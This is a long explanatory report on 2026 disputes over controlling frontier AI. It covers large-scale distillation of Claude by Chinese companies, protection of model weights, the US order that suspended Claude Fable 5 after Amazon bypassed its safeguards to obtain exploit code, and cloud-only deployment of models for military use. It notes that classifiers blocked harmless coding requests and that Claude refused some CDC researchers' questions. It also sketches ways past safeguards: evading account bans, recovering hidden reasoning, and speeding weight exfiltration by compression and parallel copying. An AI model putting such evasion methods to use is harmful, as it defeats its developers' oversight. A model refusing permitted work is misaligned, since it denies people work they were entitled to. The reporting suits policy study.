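In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, or about 16.6 million in total. That averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, so looking at one account at a time would have revealed little.

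Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But it published none of the underlying records, and its announcement includes no reply from the three companies.

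The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger. It describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
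| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, but the periods differ too much to rank the companies fairly. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. Uren reports that in the letter Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day in the later count. Either Alibaba's use increased sharply in the summer or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. The two periods overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

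Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, after the success of its R1 model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had not explained its accusations in detail. Google has also reported attempts to copy its models. Reports from three competitors make it more likely that the practice is real, but all three would gain if governments acted against their Chinese rivals.

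The US government supported these accusations in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on information from the American developers.

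### How much ability was copied

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of copying, because not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own systems for developing models. Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not give the proportion.

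The best test would be to train the same student model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The company also says that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges barely touch on those subjects. The September report gives no data for either claim.

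NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and offer no measurement. They also list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

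The agencies' account also seems to conflict with Anthropic's about who distilled Claude Fable 5. The agencies state that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3. Anthropic acknowledges only one distillation case involving Fable or the Mythos models, and it attributes that case to Zhipu. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it judged to be less well protected.

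The companies' behaviour suggests that they found Claude's answers valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. But this does not show that the companies depended on the answers, and they also have their own researchers and chips.

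Anthropic has a stake in how much the copying helped. It campaigns for limits on selling AI chips to China, and argues that Chinese progress seems to discredit those limits only because people don't realise how much of it comes from American models. This argument is stronger the more ability the companies copied. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the copying was large and deliberate and probably helped, but by an unknown amount.

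### Stealing the weights instead

Distillation produces an imperfect imitation of a model, but a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, including any abilities the developer has kept from the public. The thief can also run it where the developer can't see how it is used.

Keeping a model from the public may make it more attractive to thieves. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that because outsiders could not try Mythos, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. His testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), also described the leading American developers as relative upstarts with little experience of being targeted by sophisticated espionage. Strict control over accounts therefore has to come with strong protection for the weights.

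*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should keep out amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy victims. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority operations. If a group like GTG-1002 tried to steal Claude's weights instead of using Claude, stopping it would require level 4 or 5.

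In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This defence slows theft because the weClaude files are large. A model with one trillion weights, each stored as 8 bits, would fill a file of 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about nine days to copy it. At 1 gigabit a second, the theft would take a little over two hours.

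The limit only slows a theft, so somebody still has to notice it. A thief could halve the time by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each, with some loss of quality. A popular service sends out far more than 10 megabits a second in total, so the developer would have to apply the limit to individual machines. An intruder who controlled several machines could then copy different parts of the file at once.

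This defence does nothing against distillation, which uses answers that Anthropic's systems send out as part of normal service. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 10 kilobytes of text, which is only a guess, those systems would have sent out about 1.5 terabytes, roughly 1.5 times the size of the file in the example.

Developers can instead make the answers less useful to a copier. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, though Anthropic admits that several companies found ways to recover it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A developer that did this would have to be confident in its suspicions, because an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it.

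### After the accounts close

GTG-1002's operators didn't have Claude's weights, so they had to send a request for each new step they wanted Claude to carry out. Each ban took effect at the account's next request, and the operators then had to open another account, find another model or do the work themselves. Controlling the weights made the bans effective, but Anthropic still had to study the requests to work out whom to ban.

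If Anthropic blocks the accounts Moonshot uses to forward its customers' requests, those customers immediately stop receiving Claude's answers. But any Kimi model already trained on saved answers keeps the abilities it gained, and it runs on servers Anthropic does not control. If Moonshot publishes the model's weights, as DeepSeek does with its models, anyone who downloads them gets those abilities too.

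Even early detection may come too late. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could refuse further requests, but it could not retrieve the answers MiniMax already had, and MiniMax later launched the model.

The law probably could not do better. Lohn told the commission it was unclear whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit this kind of distillation. The Senate had introduced a bill on the subject two weeks earlier, but he thought it might not do what its title promised. Even if a court ruled against a Chinese company, it would have trouble making the company delete a model, and it could do nothing about copies that other people had downloaded.

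Closing accounts can still limit what a company copying Claude gets next. The answers it has saved reflect only what Claude could do when it wrote them, so the company needs new answers to copy a newer model's abilities. MiniMax started collecting answers from a newer Claude model within a day of its release.

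## The US order that shut off Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic chose to close the spies' and copiers' accounts, but in June 2026 the US government forced it, by letter, to withdraw two models from all customers worldwide. The government did not hold the weights or the servers, but it had legal power over the company that controlled access to them.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block dangerous requests, such as those about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

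A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials about a report in which it had bypassed the new model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

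| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 30 June | No customers yet, although the controls had ended | The same US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | The same US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

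### An export order for a model that stayed in place

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times (2026) reports these details, based on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's employees unless they were US citizens or permanent residents.

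Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never used one to control access to an AI model.

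*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials feared this, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. But the order also covered Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

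It was also unclear what Commerce was treating as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities. Commerce might have meant the model weights, which fit export law best, but controlling only the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could fix the safeguards. It might have meant dangerous answers from the models, because its rules define technology broadly enough to include information that helps someone build a cyberweapon. Or it might have meant any use of the models.

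The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, named the two models but didn't specify any particular kind of answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter is hard to reconcile with Commerce's rules. Those rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if it involves a "release", which normally means revealing something like source code. Someone who sends Claude a question sees the answer but not the weights. Commerce could reply that distillation lets customers extract a model's abilities from its answers. But programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't count sharing a finished program as a release.

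Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly be needed if the law already covered it. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

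### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order applied immediately. Because it could not cut off only foreign nationals, the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka attributes this to Anthropic's approach to privacy, arguing that the company could have cut off far fewer people if it had collected its users' nationality. That is plausible for individual subscribers but less so for businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that foreign nationals may use a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools, agents or other programs that forward requests. Checking the account holder's passport would not reveal who wrote a given request. The false documents sold on China's grey market would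 have made the check even less reliable.

The government could narrow the restriction once it had a list of users. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted it on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown reports that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned before the public one, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

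Defenders not on the list had to keep waiting for access. Axios reports that some allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered when they lost the models. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners.

### Through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many customers did not get Fable 5 directly from Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through two services, one operated by Anthropic and the other, Bedrock, by Amazon (AWS, 2026). Anthropic relied on Amazon to shut off the model on Bedrock. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice in which Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Those regions included Stockholm, where AWS had offered Fable 5 since its launch, so European customers were not protected by using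 a data centre in Europe.

GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding service on the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement. Microsoft had also offered the model through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, had announced it on Google Cloud. On 30 June Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, which suggests that Foundry and Google Cloud had lost it too. Anthropic's other models remained available during the suspension, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 if it was good enough for their work.

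Anthropic could also see more of what cloud customers did with Fable 5 than with earlier models. On Bedrock, customers' prompts and the models' answers had previously stayed with Amazon. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Fable 5 customers had to let Amazon send this material to Anthropic, which kept it for 30 days and could have people review it. Anthropic wanted to check the records for patterns of misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that the whole value of Bedrock had been its neutral position between customers and model developers.

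This requirement began at launch, so the order did not cause it, and it outlasted the order. In September, AWS (2026) announced that Fable 5.1 would have extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever Anthropic offered it. By then, Amazon and Anthropic had built a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they controlled.

### How dangerous the bypass was

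Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the shut-off did little to keep these findings from attackers, who could have used another model. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so no government could have shut it off in the same way.

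However, the tests covered only the findings in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the underlying model can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The government had more reason to worry if the bypass suggested that someone could unlock the rest of these abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replies that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but the company thinks someone will probably find one eventually.

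David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as much more serious. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026).

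Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Praise for the old version is awkward for the department that issued the order, though strong safeguards can still have a gap. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in reporting the praise. Spencer Fane mentions an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated. The letter is useful outside opinion, but it can't replace an independent repeat of Anthropic's tests.

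### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking this technique may have made little practical difference.

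Anthropic apparently dealt with the government's complaint by changing the service that runs the model, without changing the weights. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told customers of Vercel, which resells access to AI models, that they were getting the same Fable 5 as in June with updated classifiers.

The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often than the old one did, especially during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique got into this safety margin but not past it.

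Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale measures how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to do to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have given the company and the government a shared basis for their argument in June. But companies that sell the models are writing it, and they have an interest in a scale that rarely calls for a shut-off.

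DW reports that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in his letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement adds that the company will give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. The reporting commitment lets the government learn what Anthropic's monitoring finds, but it does not let officials watch the traffic themselves.

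Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane criticises the letter for setting no criteria for reinstating the requirement and for giving the company no hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remain secret.

### Was the shut-off only a lever?

The government may have shut off the models only to obtain these changes. That fits Sacks's description of the order as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act. Kessler made a similar point about other companies in July, when he told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

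That executive order invites developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly states that it creates no mandatory licence. Spencer Fane argues that the treatment of Anthropic made this voluntary scheme coercive in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. Mayer Brown dates a release matching that description to 26 June, when Fable 5 was still off. This may show that the pressure reached other companies, but OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and might have agreed to it without that pressure.

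Stopping the models also had some value by itself. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the case for halting a possible leak of dangerous capability first and examining the technical evidence later. For 18 days, nobody could use an undiscovered bypass to get hacking help from Fable 5. It is unknown how much harm this prevented, because it is unknown how close anyone was to finding one. That benefit must be weighed against the harm to defenders, who lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

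Officials hostile to Anthropic may have had other motives for the order. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This is hard to explain if the government was concerned only about capability, although no bypass of those models had caused the same alarm. Anthropic says some of its June commitments continued work it was already doing with the government, so officials may have gained less from the pressure than the list of commitments suggests.

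The public evidence shows that officials could use the order alone only to stop the whole service. To see what customers were doing, block particular requests or change the model's behaviour, they needed Anthropic's records, classifiers and engineers. The threat was effective because Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours, and would lose business for as long as the model stayed off. The evidence doesn't settle what officials intended.

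### Customers and governments abroad

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that people had always known they depended on US technology but had not really felt it. The French AI and Digital Council, in a note presented on its page *Dependence Day?* (2026), described the order as a significant step towards making it normal for American companies to cut off foreign customers.

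The European Commission began assessing the practical effects of the order. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder. The Commission had published proposals on cloud computing, AI and semiconductors nine days before the order. Fortune reports a proposal for the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

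A European model would remove only part of the dependence. eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* reports that European developers rely heavily on American-controlled cloud services and chips. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and Europe both benefit when Europeans can use the best models. G7 leaders discussed a possible "trusted-partner" framework for access to advanced US models, according to a Reuters report relayed in VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Such a framework would make cut-offs less likely for friendly countries, but the US government would still decide which countries to trust.

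Businesses can prepare for another order. Spencer Fane advises them to negotiate contract terms specifically for a government shut-off, including who pays for the disruption and how quickly the supplier must help them switch models. Greenberg Traurig recommends finding every program that might call a restricted model, including those that adopt the newest version automatically. A company that does both can keep working if its main model is shut off, and an attacker can prepare in the same way.

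## Cloud-only AI for the US military, 2026

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. OpenAI relies on a similar arrangement to limit what the US military does with its models. On 27 February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified work, but only from data centres, and it says the models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. On the same day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, whose Claude was already running inside classified networks. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war, and Anthropic told the courts it had no way to do so.

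### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, lists three "red lines". OpenAI does not want its technology used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI describes four safeguards. It will run its models only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as drones. It will operate its own "safety stack", including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work alongside the government. The fourth safeguard is the contract, which OpenAI says it could terminate if the department broke the terms.

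The contract is weaker on weapons than the red line. It allows all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". OpenAI says that later changes to the rules cannot loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording gives a date for the directive, but the sentence about human control has no date. If the contract alone cannot guarantee the red line, the guarantee depends heavily on keeping the AI system in the cloud.

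### Why the cloud is supposed to keep the model out of weapons

OpenAI argues in one sentence that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would require edge deployment. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and it must be able to do this when it has no connection.
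2. A weapon that must work without a connection has to carry the model that makes these decisions.
3. OpenAI's models run only in data centres, so no weapon carries one.
4. Therefore, no OpenAI model can make these decisions for a fully autonomous weapon.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, supports the first premise. Schneider interviewed him shortly after the agreement in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz described how Russian jamming kept cutting the links between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones. Some Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack by themselves if they lose the link in the last kilometre. He thinks effective autonomous weapons will generally have no data link, and that a cloud-only system therefore can't be part of one. He added that this depends on the current state of the technology.

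Horowitz also said this was true almost by definition, which goes too far. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on data links, so a drone constantly connected to a model in a data centre would still count as autonomous if no person checked the model's decisions. Such a drone would be a poor choice against Russia, which can jam the connection, but it might work well against an enemy that can't.

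Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is narrower than OpenAI's red line. OpenAI promises that its technology will not *direct* autonomous weapons, but the argument shows only that its models will not be on board the weapons making the final decisions.

### A gradient between cloud and edge

According to Transformer, The Atlantic reported that Anthropic rejects OpenAI's premise because the line between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can relay signals to each other in a mesh network that includes data centres. Designers build the drones to survive without a connection, but the military will want to keep them connected whenever it can because the most capable models are in the cloud.

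Transformer adds that drones of the kind already used in Ukraine often combine on-board and cloud AI. A small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, judges whether something is a target, and everything else happens in the cloud. Transformer also quotes The Verge, which reported that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even when a machine on the spot makes the final decision. The Verge relied on an unnamed source familiar with the AI companies' negotiations with the Pentagon.

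This objection is that a model can do much of a weapon's work while running only in a data centre. It does not challenge OpenAI's second and third premises.

### A drone that uses two models

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence unit. A large model in a data centre reads intelligence reports and aerial images, finds 40 vehicles that may belong to the unit, and ranks them. An officer approves five. For each drone, the model then plots a route around known jammers and writes a mission file containing the route, a search area and a description of the vehicle to attack. The crew loads the file and launches the drone.

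On the way, the drone receives updates from the cloud model through other drones. In the last kilometre, jamming cuts the connection. The small vision model on board compares the camera's images with the description, and when it finds a match, the drone dives.

If the company that runs the large model withdraws it, the effect depends on how far the mission has got.

| Stage | Cloud model withdrawn before launch | Cloud model withdrawn after launch |
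|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Planners get no new lists but keep any they have saved | The drone keeps its target, and the cloud model can't give it another |
| Route | Planners must plot the route some other way, unless the mission file is finished | The drone gets no more updates and follows the stored route |
| Strike | The strike can go ahead if the crew has a finished mission file | The strike goes ahead, unless the drone needs the cloud's permission to attack |

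Engineers could build the drone to require the cloud model's approval just before it attacks. Withdrawing the model would then stop the strike, but so would enemy jamming. The drone can't distinguish jamming from the company ending the service, so a drone that can carry on through jamming can also carry on after the company withdraws the model.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, and OpenAI's 35-second switch for its own research could take nearly all of that time. AI did not create this problem, however. Horowitz points out that militaries have used radar-guided missiles since the 1980s, and nobody controls those after launch either.

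Withdrawing the cloud model would disrupt an army that plans hundreds of daily attacks with it more than it would disrupt any single drone. The army would have to go back to slower methods or switch to another company's model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, so the interruption might be short.

### Whether OpenAI could tell that nobody had checked

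If no officer looked at the list and a program sent the top five vehicles straight to the drones as mission files, the system as a whole would select and attack targets without human involvement. The model would have chosen those targets. This would cross OpenAI's red line, even though the model would still be in the data centre.

OpenAI would receive the same images, reports, and instruction to rank vehicles as before, and the officer's decision would take place in the military's own systems. The Verge's source said classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed the model's choice of target before the strike. The department could send OpenAI a record of each approval, but OpenAI would have to trust that the record was accurate.

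Staff with clearances could do better than a classifier, because they can ask how the army uses the lists. OpenAI's published terms do not specify how many of these staff there will be, what they may see, whether they can stop anything, or who decides if OpenAI and the department disagree about a use. The Verge's source claimed that OpenAI's classifiers are not allowed to block an action the government considers legal. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, and only the complete contract could settle the matter. A few days after the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

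Human review may also be a weak check. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* discusses Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to produce huge target lists for a human operator to approve. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a campaign group on robot weapons, accepts that this falls outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons, but he is still concerned because people come to rely on the AI's choices and it is unclear how carefully they vet each one. Horowitz similarly worries that senior commanders may trust an AI dashboard more than they should. Such dashboards can run entirely in the cloud.

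OpenAI's terms don't directly answer the gradient objection. The closest reply is OpenAI's answer when asked whether the deal would let the military use its models to power autonomous weapons. OpenAI says no, citing cloud-only deployment, its safety stack, the contract and existing law, with its own staff as additional assurance. It could fairly say that it never relied on the cloud alone. But the other safeguards depend on OpenAI knowing how the military uses the models' answers, or on the department keeping its word.

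OpenAI's answer to the same question about mass surveillance cites the safety stack, the contract, the law and its staff, but not cloud-only deployment. That omission makes sense, because analysing millions of personal records would be done in a data centre anyway. After three days OpenAI added contract language that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also says the department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

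Cloud-only deployment still gives OpenAI some control. If the company's account is right, the department has no copy of the weights to install in a drone and must send a request for each new list or route. OpenAI's classifiers can examine these requests, and the company could refuse later ones.

### How Claude left Anthropic's control

Anthropic had much less control over Claude in classified systems. Claude became available there in late 2024 on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, and was by public accounts the first large language model available in such systems. From March 2025 national security agencies used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for them.

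The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a model gets into these systems. It draws on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, and the government did not rebut his account.

Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department then test it on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. If the model passes, it goes into use, and from then on Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores.

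To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model rather than patch the old one like ordinary software. The department tests the new model before using it, and until then the old model stays unchanged.

Claude Gov also runs on cloud servers, so knowing that a model runs in the cloud is not enough to know who is in control. The two companies differ in who operates the service around the model.

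| Ability | OpenAI, according to its published terms | Anthropic, according to the evidence in California |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system does | Through classifiers and cleared staff | None |
| Preventing particular acts | Through the safety stack | Only through refusals trained into the model before delivery |
| Changing its behaviour | By updating classifiers or the model | By offering a new model, which the department tests first |
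| Stopping it | By terminating the contract; the terms mention no technical switch | None for a model already in use |

When Anthropic delivers a model, it gives up nearly all control over it except the behaviour trained into the weights, which goes wherever the model goes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US health agency, found that Claude refused some of its researchers' questions. The CDC was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the CDC and its suppliers to fix the problem. Trained refusals are a crude form of upstream control because the developer must choose them before it knows who will ask and why.

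### Contract terms as a means of control

Anthropic relied on a contract to keep Claude Gov from being used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its usage policy for the department prohibited both uses but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

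A company can enforce a contract only if it finds out about a breach. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was true. Anthropic had to ask because it couldn't check for itself. It disputes that asking signalled disapproval, but the question alarmed the Pentagon, which later used it as evidence against the company.

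Even if Anthropic had discovered a breach, the installed model would have kept running. The company could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next model. These remedies may matter over months or years, but they can't stop an operation already under way.

The contract still mattered enough that in autumn 2025 the department began insisting on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to help with research on making them more reliable. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to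 assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

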